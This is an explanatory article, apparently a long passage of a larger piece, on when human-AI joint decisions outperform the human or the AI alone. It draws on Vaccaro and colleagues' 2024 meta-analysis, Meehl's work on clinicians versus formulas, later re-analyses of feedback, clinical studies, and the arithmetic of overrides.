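# Human-AI collaboration compared with AI acting alone: when joint decisions beat either party

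## What does it mean for a human and an AI to do better together?

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work on the same task, and some procedure combines their contributions into one result. For example, a radiologist reads a scan with a program's markings on it, a judge receives a risk score before a bail hearing, or an analyst asks a language model for a forecast before settling on a number. In most cases, the person makes the final decision. The usual argument for collaboration is that people and machines have different strengths, so each should catch some of the other's mistakes.

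Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people did better with AI help than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Both results can be true because they compare the pair with different baselines. Psychologists had found much the same pattern decades earlier with formulas that a clerk could work out on paper.

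### Three conditions, two comparisons

The *human alone* is the unaided person. The *AI alone* is the system's answer when nobody can change it. The *joint system* is the two working together under a stated procedure. The same person and AI can score quite differently depending on whether the person sees the AI's answer first, last, or only on some cases. A *three-arm study* measures all three conditions on the same task.

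Write H, A and J for the average scores of the human alone, the AI alone and the joint system. Then:

- *augmentation* means J > H: the joint system does better than the unaided person;
- *synergy* means J > max(H, A): the joint system does better than both.

Many papers call synergy "complementarity". *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it through errors instead of scores. The joint system's loss must be lower than that of either the human or the AI alone, which is equivalent to scoring higher than both.

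Synergy always implies augmentation. Augmentation guarantees synergy only when the person is the better party, because max(H, A) is then H and the two tests are the same. When the AI is the better party, a joint system can score between H and A, which improves on the person alone but falls short of the AI alone. Most of the disagreement over whether "human plus AI" works comes from results in this range.

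Both tests average over all cases and participants, so a joint system can show synergy and still perform worse than the most skilled person in the sample, or worse than the AI on some kinds of cases.

### One design, several tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment from Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), which used one design for several tasks. The researchers recruited 225 online workers and gave each of them 30 items to label. Depending on the task, workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, what satellite images showed, or which species birds belonged to. Some worked without AI, and some saw an AI's answer for every item. A third group saw the AI's answers plus, on ten items, a short note on how often the AI was right about items of that kind.

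The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers fixed in advance. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 3 of 10 from two categories where they made it deliberately weak. These categories were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks in the review task, and two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers in the bird task. The AI was therefore right on 22 of 30 items, or 73%, but the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

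These are the scores that Vaccaro and colleagues give for two of the tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Joint system | Joint system minus human alone | Joint system minus better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The hotel review task showed augmentation without synergy. People with the AI did far better than people without it, but they would have done better still by copying the AI's answer every time. The bird task showed synergy, because people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

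If the researchers had never computed the AI's own score, the hotel reviews would show a gain of 14 points and the birds a gain of 9, and a reader would conclude that the collaboration worked well on both and best on the reviews. The reader could not correct that impression from the two remaining columns, because a joint score of 69% would be synergy if the AI scored 60% alone and a loss if it scored 73%. A study without an AI-alone arm can establish augmentation but not synergy, so Vaccaro and colleagues left such studies out of their analysis. They note that much of the work on generative AI lacks this arm.

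The joint scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the participants who also read the notes about the AI's weak categories. The gains that Cabrera and colleagues report for that group centre on 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds, which closely fits the table. Synergy on the birds appeared only in that group, so showing people the AI's answer was not enough. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the answer did worse than people with no AI, apparently because they trusted it over their own judgment. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, a plain-language account of the meta-analysis, repeats the bird figures without mentioning the notes, so a reader could easily miss that they mattered. The statistical evidence for the overall gain on the birds is also weak (p = 0.048, with about 25 people in each group).

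The hotel reviews are the more instructive failure. Judging a review is a choice between two options, so reversing an AI that is right 20% of the time on some category gives the right answer 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed it wherever a note put its accuracy below half would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without any skill at spotting fakes, so synergy was possible. In practice, the notes made people follow the AI more on the ordinary reviews, but accuracy on the weak categories did not measurably improve. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants knew the AI was probably wrong on those categories but still did not know whether to overrule it.

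Vaccaro and colleagues guess that the two tasks differ because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. But on the satellite images from the same experiment, unaided participants scored about 90%, well above the AI's 73%, and neither the AI's answers nor the notes significantly changed overall accuracy. A skilled person who already catches the AI's errors may have little to gain from it.

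### Measuring the gap

Researchers measure performance in different units, such as percentages, minutes or marks out of seven. To pool the results, Vaccaro and colleagues convert each difference in performance to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two mean scores divided by their standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If the joint system averages 69%, the AI alone averages 73%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, g is about −0.4. The size of that difference falls between what researchers conventionally call a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

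The sign and size of synergy leave out a good deal. Ferrario and colleagues point out that synergy is purely relative: if the person scores 40% and the AI 45%, a joint system at 50% shows synergy but is wrong half the time. Synergy also doesn't account for time or effort, so an extra point of accuracy counts the same whether it took a glance or an hour of deliberation. An average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients or defendants. And measuring synergy requires the right answers, so we can only use it to evaluate a procedure on past cases, which doesn't directly help someone decide whom to believe in a new case.

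Augmentation is a sensible measure when law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the AI, because the practical question is then whether the person does better with help. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this but object to claims that go further, since most people who praise human-AI teams assume that the team beats both members (otherwise one would just use the better member). In the MIT Sloan piece, Vaccaro advises organisations that could use the person alone, the AI alone or both together to test all three in randomised experiments, because firms tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

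### Ways of combining the two

"Together" covers several quite different procedures.

- Advice, with the human deciding. The AI gives an answer and the person accepts it, alters it or ignores it. More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis had a person make the final decision after input from the AI.
- A second opinion. The person reaches a judgement first and only then sees the AI's, or the two judge separately and a disagreement triggers another look.
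- Deferral. A rule sends each case either to the AI or to a person, so only one of them decides it. The rule might, for instance, keep a case with the AI when its confidence is higher than its estimate of the person's.
- Splitting the task into parts. An AI drafts a summary and a person edits it; or a physical therapist picks out the relevant features of a patient's movements and the AI turns them into an assessment.
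- Statistical averaging. A formula merges two numerical answers, and neither party needs to know what the other thought.

The choice of procedure limits what the joint system can achieve. Under deferral, or whenever a person picks between their own answer and the AI's, the final answer is one of those two, so a case that both parties got wrong stays wrong. Averaging can produce a right answer from two wrong ones. If the person estimates 80, the AI estimates 120 and the truth is 100, their mean is exactly right. Ferrario and colleagues add that exchanging information can also lead to an answer neither party started with, as when a doctor and an AI that began with different diagnoses settle on a third.

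### Clinicians and formulas

Researchers were comparing experts with mechanical rules long before modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about forecasts such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule (a table, a point score, an equation) turns the same information into a forecast, the same way every time. The dispute was about how to combine data of any kind. In one early study, the data entered into the equation were the kind of vague impressions psychiatrists formed in their ordinary work, and the equation still predicted much better than the psychiatric staff.

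Meehl found about 20 studies that compared statistical prediction with expert judgment. In every one, the statistical method equalled or beat the expert, although many of the equations were far from the best possible.

A common objection was that frequencies apply to groups and patients are individuals. Gordon Allport, a leading personality psychologist, had argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport's reasoning was that he either will or won't, and someone who fully understood his life could say which. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But nobody has that full understanding, and someone forecasting for 100 such delinquents will be right about 80 times by predicting that all of them will reoffend. To do better, an expert has to correctly identify more of the 20 who won't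 reoffend than he misjudges of the 80 who will.

According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, Meehl moved the question to the centre of applied psychology, and his early conclusion in favour of statistical prediction has held up. In a preface added in 1996, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl pointed to a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, published in 2000, that covered 136 studies from many fields. By his summary, no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician.

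These were mostly contests between an expert and a formula. The obvious alternative is a joint system, in which the expert sees the formula's answer and can depart from it when they know better. Meehl himself gave the best example of when they should. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. Later writers used the term *broken-leg case* for any case where the person knows a decisive fact that the model does not use.

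Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl addressed the reply in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). If experts are good at spotting broken legs, then experts who see the formula's output and may overrule it should beat the formula. In the few studies that had tested this, clinicians were more accurate when they always followed the formula. In one of them, Leli and Filskov's study of diagnosing brain impairment, clinicians did better with the formula's result than without it, but still did worse than the formula alone. Today this would be called augmentation without synergy, the same pattern found with hotel reviews some forty years later.

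Dawes, Faust and Meehl's explanation was that clinicians see too many exceptions. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly decisive. Clinicians usually have only an impression, such as that a patient seems unusually motivated, which feels decisive but predicts much less. Overruling a formula raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and in these studies it did not. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians might outperform the formula if they overruled it more sparingly, but in 1989 nobody had tested this properly.

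## What do the pooled experiments show?

Dawes, Faust and Meehl had only a handful of studies in which experts could overrule a formula. Researchers have since run more than a hundred such experiments with machine-learning systems instead of formulas. Vaccaro and colleagues tried to collect all the suitable ones published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance, searched three academic databases, and then searched the references of each qualifying paper and the papers that cited it. The database search returned 5,126 papers. Across both searches, 74 papers qualified.

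To qualify, a paper had to report an original experiment that tested people alone, an AI alone, and the two working together. The sample therefore contains only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone. The paper also had to give enough detail to calculate Hedges' g. Simulations and interview studies did not count. When a paper showed its results only in a chart, Vaccaro and colleagues asked its authors for the numbers, and if nobody replied they measured the chart with software.

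The 74 papers contain 106 experiments but 370 effect sizes, because researchers often tried several versions of an AI or scored the same work in several ways. Treating effect sizes from the same experiment as independent findings would overstate the evidence. For example, if six groups each see a different AI display and are all compared with the same group working without AI, a poor performance by the unaided group would make all six displays look too good.

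Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which separates three sources of variation: chance in who took part, differences between results within an experiment, and differences between experiments. They allowed the true effect to differ between experiments, so the pooled figure estimates the average of many true effects.

### The average result

The joint systems did slightly worse than the better of the two parties (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments showed no synergy on average. They did clearly better than the unaided person (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74), which is a medium to large augmentation effect.

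A third comparison, which is in the paper's supplement and gets much less attention, compares the joint system with the AI alone in every experiment, including those where the AI was the weaker party. The joint system performed better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. This result matters to anyone who cites the meta-analysis as a reason to take people out of decisions, because it gives no sign that replacing every joint system in the sample with the AI alone would have raised average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues write that using either a human or an AI alone would have been better than using the systems researchers had tested, which is true for someone who already knows whether the human or the AI is better at the task.

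The results behind the average were fairly evenly split. Among the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the joint system beat the better party in 140, or 44%. Some of those wins are surely due to chance, but synergy was not rare.

The table shows how synergy varied across the groups that Vaccaro and colleagues compared.

| Group | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
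| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – yes/no answers | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| – choice among categories | 180 | +0.11 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
| – numerical answers | 24 | −0.81 | −1.20 to −0.43 |
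| AI explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

### Who was better alone

The largest difference in the table comes from whether the person or the AI was better alone. The joint system usually beat both when the person was better, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

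When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, the joint system beat the person by 0.74 standard deviations and trailed the AI by 0.54. Together these put the AI's lead at about 1.3 standard deviations. People with access to the AI's answers closed somewhat more than half of that gap, which is a large improvement but still leaves much of the AI's accuracy unused. These figures are approximate because the two comparisons don't use exactly the same standard deviation.

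The gain is more surprising where the person was better. The AIs in that group were often far weaker than the people, since the joint system beat the AI alone by 2.20, yet seeing the AI's answers still helped. The gain of 0.46 is probably slightly too high. Synergy and augmentation are the same comparison here, so the two figures should match, but the regression over all 370 effect sizes gives 0.46 for one and 0.40 for the other. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed the human-better results separately, both were 0.39.

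These figures describe a correlation across experiments. Researchers did not randomize whether people were better than the AI at a task, so the tasks where people beat the AI may also differ in other ways that make collaboration easier. Still, the pattern is strong and fits the older findings on clinicians and formulas.

### Decisions and creation

Vaccaro and colleagues define a decision task as one where people choose among set options or give a number, and a creation task as one that calls for an open response, such as a summary, an image or a piece of code. Decision tasks showed a loss of 0.27, and creation tasks showed a gain of 0.19. The gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with many routine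 parts that the AI can take over.

MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), presented this contrast to a wide audience as a claim that partnerships "showed much promise in creative tasks". The support for that claim is weak, because it rests on 34 effect sizes and an interval that includes zero.

The contrast could also simply reflect which party was better at each kind of task, rather than the nature of creative work. On creation tasks, the joint system beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the human alone by 0.52, which suggests that the human was usually better than the AI. On decision tasks, it beat the AI by 0.22 and the human by 0.65, which suggests the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic in a separate regression, so they can't tell whether creation tasks favour collaboration or the AIs of 2020–2023 were just poor at open-ended work. If the AIs were the reason,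 the creation result is out of date, because language models now write and code far better.

Results also varied with the type of decision. The losses came from yes/no judgements and numerical estimates. When people chose among several categories, as in labelling images, the average effect was slightly positive and not distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues don't offer a reason for the difference, but it means the −0.27 does not describe decisions in general.

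### Explanations, confidence and divided work

Much research on human-AI teams has tried to help people judge the AI's advice by showing them an explanation or the AI's confidence in each answer. An explanation might highlight the words that led a program to call a review fake. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of either method on synergy or augmentation. Synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. It was slightly higher when confidence was displayed (−0.12 against −0.29), but the difference could easily be chance. Synergy averaged −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers spend less effort on explanations and confidence displays, and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

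Almost nobody had tested the division of labour. In only three experiments, which supply four effect sizes, did researchers decide beforehand which parts of the work would go to the person and which to the AI. The average was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion. The individual results are more informative:

- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give feedback on the features an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
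- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) used deferral to classify images, with the AI passing on those where it expected a person to do better. This reached 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- Lai and colleagues (2022) had an AI draft summaries of online posts for people to edit. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while people writing from scratch scored 5.8 and the AI alone 4.7.

Starting from the AI's draft made people's summaries slightly worse, so a fixed division of work does not guarantee synergy. In the two experiments that did show synergy, the AI was the better party, a situation in which joint systems usually do worse than the AI alone.

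### How solid is the average loss?

The result does not depend on any single experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues removed each effect size, experiment and paper in turn, and the synergy estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19. It was −0.25 without outliers and −0.21 without the numbers they had to estimate from charts or other reported figures.

Publication bias is a bigger worry for augmentation than for synergy. If researchers don't publish disappointing results, the small experiments that are published will tend to show unusually large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern for augmentation, so the 0.64 estimate may be too high. They didn't find it for synergy, perhaps because authors and journals have cared more about whether AI helps people than about whether the pair beats the AI.

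A more serious problem is that the experiments disagree widely. Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain, was 97.7%. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about two in five are positive, which is close to the 44% of observed results that favoured the joint system. Grouping the results by who was better alone does not remove much of this spread, since heterogeneity was still 98.1% among the results where the AI was better. An organisation can therefore learn very little from the average of −0.23 about whether its own joint system works.

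The average also rose over time, from −0.56 in papers from 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues cautiously suggest that the design of joint systems may have improved. But the joint system's margin over the AI alone rose sharply over the same years, from −0.21 in 2020 to 0.82 in 2022, while its margin over unaided people changed little until 2023. We would expect this pattern if researchers had simply begun to study tasks where the AI was weaker.

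A person made the final decision in nearly all the systems, so the experiments mostly test how well people use advice and provide little evidence about other ways to combine human and machine judgement. Most of the systems also predate today's language models. Many were simple statistical models or image classifiers, and for 65 of the 370 effect sizes the "AI" was a mock-up whose answers the researchers controlled, as in the hotel-review and bird experiment.

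#### A possible bias in the baseline

Another problem with using "the better of the two" as a baseline is that it makes synergy look too low. Vaccaro and colleagues pick whichever party has the higher measured average in each experiment. These averages depend partly on luck, and the higher one tends to be the luckier one, so the baseline will be too high on average.

For example, suppose that people, the AI and the joint system all have a true accuracy of 75%, so the true synergy is zero. The human-alone group has 50 members whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the group's average will typically miss the true value by about 1.4 points. Suppose the AI scores exactly 75% on the test items. The baseline is the higher of the group's average and the AI's score, so it is never below 75% and averages about 75.6%. Across many such experiments, the measured synergy would average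 about −0.06 standard deviations instead of zero.

If both averages contain independent errors of the same size s, around the same true score μ, then

E[max(H, A)] = μ + s/√π ≈ μ + 0.56s.

With 25 people instead of 50, s is 2 points, the baseline is about 1.1 points too high, and the measured synergy averages −0.11. This is the worst case, because it assumes the parties are truly tied. When the gap between them is large, chance rarely changes which one scores higher, so the bias almost disappears.

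Small sets of test items can add more noise. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that some researchers estimated accuracy from 500 images and others from as few as 15, and their weighting of the experiments does not account for this difference. An AI's score on 15 images can easily differ by 10 percentage points from its long-run accuracy. However, if the people using the AI judged the same 15 images, an easy set would raise their score too, so part of this error cancels out when the two scores are compared.

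The bias therefore probably accounts for some of the −0.23, but it seems unlikely to produce a loss as large as the 0.54 in the experiments where the AI was better. In the experiments where the person was better, some human-alone groups scored well by luck, which makes the joint system look worse by comparison, so the true gain may be slightly larger than the measured one.

None of the four reviewers whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* raised this point, but they did reshape the paper. The first submission covered only 25 papers and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early language model. One reviewer asked Vaccaro and colleagues to drop the experiments and expand the review. The same reviewer later objected to calling any improvement over the unaided person "weak synergy", because by that standard people also have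 synergy with Google and PowerPoint, and suggested "augmentation" instead.

Another reviewer questioned comparing averages. The reviewer argued that people stay involved in decisions such as radiology or bail because of rare but serious errors, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they catch the worst mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and suggested measures that weight errors by severity. The pooled figures don't include such weights, so they can't show whether catching those mistakes makes up for lower average accuracy.

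### Did the participants get a chance to learn?

Participants in these experiments usually had little chance to find out how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, recorded how each experiment in the same 74 papers worked. In a typical one, a person judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice cases. All 370 effect sizes came from artificial settings rather than routine practice.

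They were most interested in outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after each case or, in a few conditions, after a batch of cases. By their count, only 10 of the 74 papers included it, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. Without feedback, participants who overrule the AI never learn whether they were right to, so those who misjudge when to trust it have little reason to change.

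Berger and colleagues then compared synergy with and without feedback. They ran many statistical models with different assumptions, including some that correct for publication bias, and averaged the results, giving more weight to the models that fitted the data better. They report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 21 means the data are 21 times as probable if an effect exists as if it doesn't, and a value near 1 means the data provide little evidence either way.

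| Condition | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Across all the studies, the evidence that feedback mattered was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.4. It was much stronger among the results with AI explanations, where the Bayes factor was 21. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so we can't be confident that this combination produces synergy. Explanations without feedback were more clearly associated with a loss. Since 148 of the 172 effect sizes for explanations were measured without feedback, this could be why explanations made no difference on average in the original meta-analysis.

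Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when to trust the AI's reasons. An explanation might identify the feature that drove the AI's answer, and feedback then shows whether answers based on that feature tend to be right. This is plausible, but one of their results fits it less well. Among the studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference (a Bayes factor of 0.6). Yet feedback alone should teach people how often they and the AI are right, and if that knowledge helped much, feedback should have made a difference in those studies too. Perhaps people also need to learn which cases the AI gets wrong.

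Another weakness in the case for feedback is that none of the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. All the comparisons are between different experiments, and researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, run more trials, or use an AI closer to human accuracy. Berger and colleagues added each characteristic from the original meta-analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the results didn't change. This supports the finding, but adding one characteristic at a time can't rule out that a combination of them, or something nobody recorded, explains the results.

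The strongest comparison also rests on little data, just 24 effect sizes that combine explanations with feedback, drawn from a few papers. Some of the coding counts differ too. Berger and colleagues count 172 effect sizes with explanations where Vaccaro and colleagues count 142, and the supplement lists eleven papers with feedback although the text refers to ten. These discrepancies may well be harmless, but with only 24 effect sizes, reclassifying a few conditions could change the estimate.

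However, the averages may understate what feedback can do. Most papers report one score for the whole session, which mixes the early cases, before anyone could have learned anything, with the later ones. Only three of the feedback papers tracked performance over time. Berger and colleagues also examined three experiments for which they could get data on individual cases, and found that participants moved towards a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

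The re-analysis also suggests that the evidence for the headline result, that joint systems do worse on average than the better party, is weaker than the original p-value of 0.005 implies. Without feedback, the estimated loss was 0.17, with a Bayes factor of only 1.4, which barely favours a loss over no effect. At the midpoint between the feedback and no-feedback estimates, the Bayes factor was 0.285, which favours an average of zero by about 3.5 to 1. This does not directly retest the headline estimate of −0.23, because the midpoint gives the feedback results half the weight when they make up about a quarter of the data. The re-analysis does not challenge the contrast between experiments where the AI was better and those where the person was.

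Randomising feedback in an experiment would be a fairly cheap way to answer the causal question, but the answer might not carry over to real work. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn well when feedback is prompt and accurate, and badly when it is noisy or late. Many professionals learn the outcome of a decision only months later, if at all.

### Clinical studies and language models

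A 2025 meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Liu and colleagues also found that simultaneous review, in which clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, worked better than a sequential hand-off from one party to the other.

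Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, give a similar account of an analysis of 52 studies, and add that the effects varied with the clinician's expertise. Neither summary gives the size of the advantage for simultaneous review. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the order of work, because hospitals and researchers may use hand-offs and simultaneous review for different tasks. The advantage is therefore a reason to test both arrangements, but not yet to abandon sequential ones.

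Strong and colleagues also reviewed 140 studies of human-AI collaboration in healthcare, published between 2015 and October 2025. About 86% reported positive findings. Most of these findings concern augmentation or softer outcomes such as user acceptance, so the figure doesn't show that collaboration works far better than the meta-analyses suggest. Among the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 can't show synergy. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as an estimate of effectiveness, because the outcomes varied so much and many of the studies took place in controlled settings.

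There is even less pooled evidence on language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones that met their criteria. Only two could be included in the pooled estimate of accuracy in diagnosis and interpretation. Clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the models helped or hurt accuracy.

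Two studies with combined scores for diagnosis and patient management gave a firmer result, an improvement of 4.9 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). Even so, Wang and colleagues calculate that a new study in a different setting could plausibly show anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Three studies showed no overall time saving. Language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26–36% of the output contained factual errors.

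These comparisons mostly concern augmentation. Where researchers had also tested the language model alone, clinicians working with it did not consistently beat it.

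## Under what conditions can a joint decision beat both parties?

Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that overruling a formula helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. For yes-or-no tasks, this can be written as an exact condition, which gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Numerical estimates are different because the average of two wrong estimates can be right.

### How often does an override have to be right?

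Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and a person reverses 10% of its answers at random. On average, nine in ten of those reversals make a right answer wrong, and the tenth makes a wrong answer right. The reversals therefore remove 9 percentage points of accuracy and add 1, which lowers it to 82%.

Someone who picks their reversals well can do better. Let A be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its answers that the person reverses, and q the share of those reversals that hit an AI error. The accuracy of the joint system is then

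J = A + r(2q − 1).

The joint system beats the AI only if q is above one half. Because only 10% of the AI's answers are wrong, the person has to find errors at five times the rate of someone choosing answers at random just to match the AI. If the AI is 99% accurate, the person has to find them at fifty times the random rate.

With more than two possible answers the test is stricter, because the person has to spot the AI's error and also supply the right answer. If their replacement is right two times in three when the AI is wrong, more than 60% of the AI answers they overrule have to be wrong for the joint decisions to be more accurate than the AI's own.

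A person can be good at a task and still fail to improve on the AI's accuracy. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of cases, with the AI right in 18 of those percentage points and the person right in 8. To beat the 90% they would score by always copying the AI, the person has to recognise enough of the cases where they are right and the AI is wrong. If they settled every disagreement correctly, they would reach 98%, since both are wrong on only 2% of cases.

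That ceiling drops if the two tend to be wrong on the same cases. Write e_H and e_A for the two error rates and ρ for the *error correlation*, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Then

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_A + ρ·√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_A(1 − e_A)).

If the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is 0.4, both are wrong on 6.8% of cases, so choosing perfectly between their answers gives 93.2% accuracy. At a correlation of about 0.67, the person is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, so choosing between their answers can't improve on the AI.

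### Eight patterns of reliance

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) build a general theory from counts like these in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* For each decision, they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. Writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in that order, gives eight "reliance patterns".

| Pattern | What happened |
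|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone was right |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong |
| 101 | Correct override: the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person prevailed |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one |
| 011 | The person accepted a correction from the AI |
| 010 | Wrong override: the AI was right, the person was wrong, and the person prevailed |
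| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right |
| 000 | Everyone was wrong |

The joint system's accuracy is the total probability of the patterns that end in 1. The AI's accuracy is the total for the patterns with a 1 in the middle. Two patterns, 011 and 111, appear in both sums and cancel when we subtract:

J − A = P(101) + P(001) − P(010) − P(110).

The same subtraction for the person gives

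J − H = P(011) + P(001) − P(100) − P(110).

Synergy means that both differences are positive.

People rarely abandon an answer that the AI shares, so 001 and 110 are usually rare. Campagner and colleagues use *Agreement* for a procedure in which neither ever happens. *Human Correction* means that the person overrides the AI correctly more often than wrongly, or P(101) > P(010). *Algorithmic Correction* means that the person accepts more good corrections from the AI than bad ones, or P(011) > P(100). Their main theorem is that, under Agreement, synergy occurs exactly when both of these conditions hold.

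If we already know which party is better, a joint system that beats that party also beats the other, so only one condition matters. That condition is Human Correction when the AI is better and Algorithmic Correction when the person is better.

These conditions don't assume anything about how people think or whether errors are independent. They are just arithmetic, so they're safe to rely on, but they can't predict much because they all refer to the final decisions, which researchers only have after running the trial.

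"Appropriate reliance" usually means that people follow the AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if people accept right advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. People can meet both conditions and still make less accurate decisions than the AI would alone.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the person and the AI are both right on 70 and both wrong on 5, only the AI is right on 20, and only the person is right on 5. When they disagree, the person accepts the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where it is right and rejects it in 3 of the 5 where it is wrong. The joint system gets 88 right, more than the person's 75 but fewer than the AI's 90, because the person overrides the AI wrongly 5 times and correctly only 3 times.

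### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of clinicians. In each study, the clinician gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the colorectal and X-ray studies and simulated in the other five. The table gives their counts, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

| Study | Decisions | Human alone | AI alone | Joint system | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Joint system minus better party |
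|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | −3.0 points |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 840 | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | −3.6 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 5,149 | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, bowel inflammation | 4,480 | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | −0.5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 4,336 | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | +1.6 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 10,580 | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | +3.4 |
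| Spinal X-rays | 288 | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | +9.4 |

The knee MRI study illustrates the identity. The radiologists made 202 correct overrides and once reached the right answer after both they and the AI had started wrong. They also made 238 wrong overrides and abandoned 11 right answers that the AI shared. The net change was 203 − 249 = −46 correct decisions out of 1,548, which put them 3 percentage points below the AI alone.

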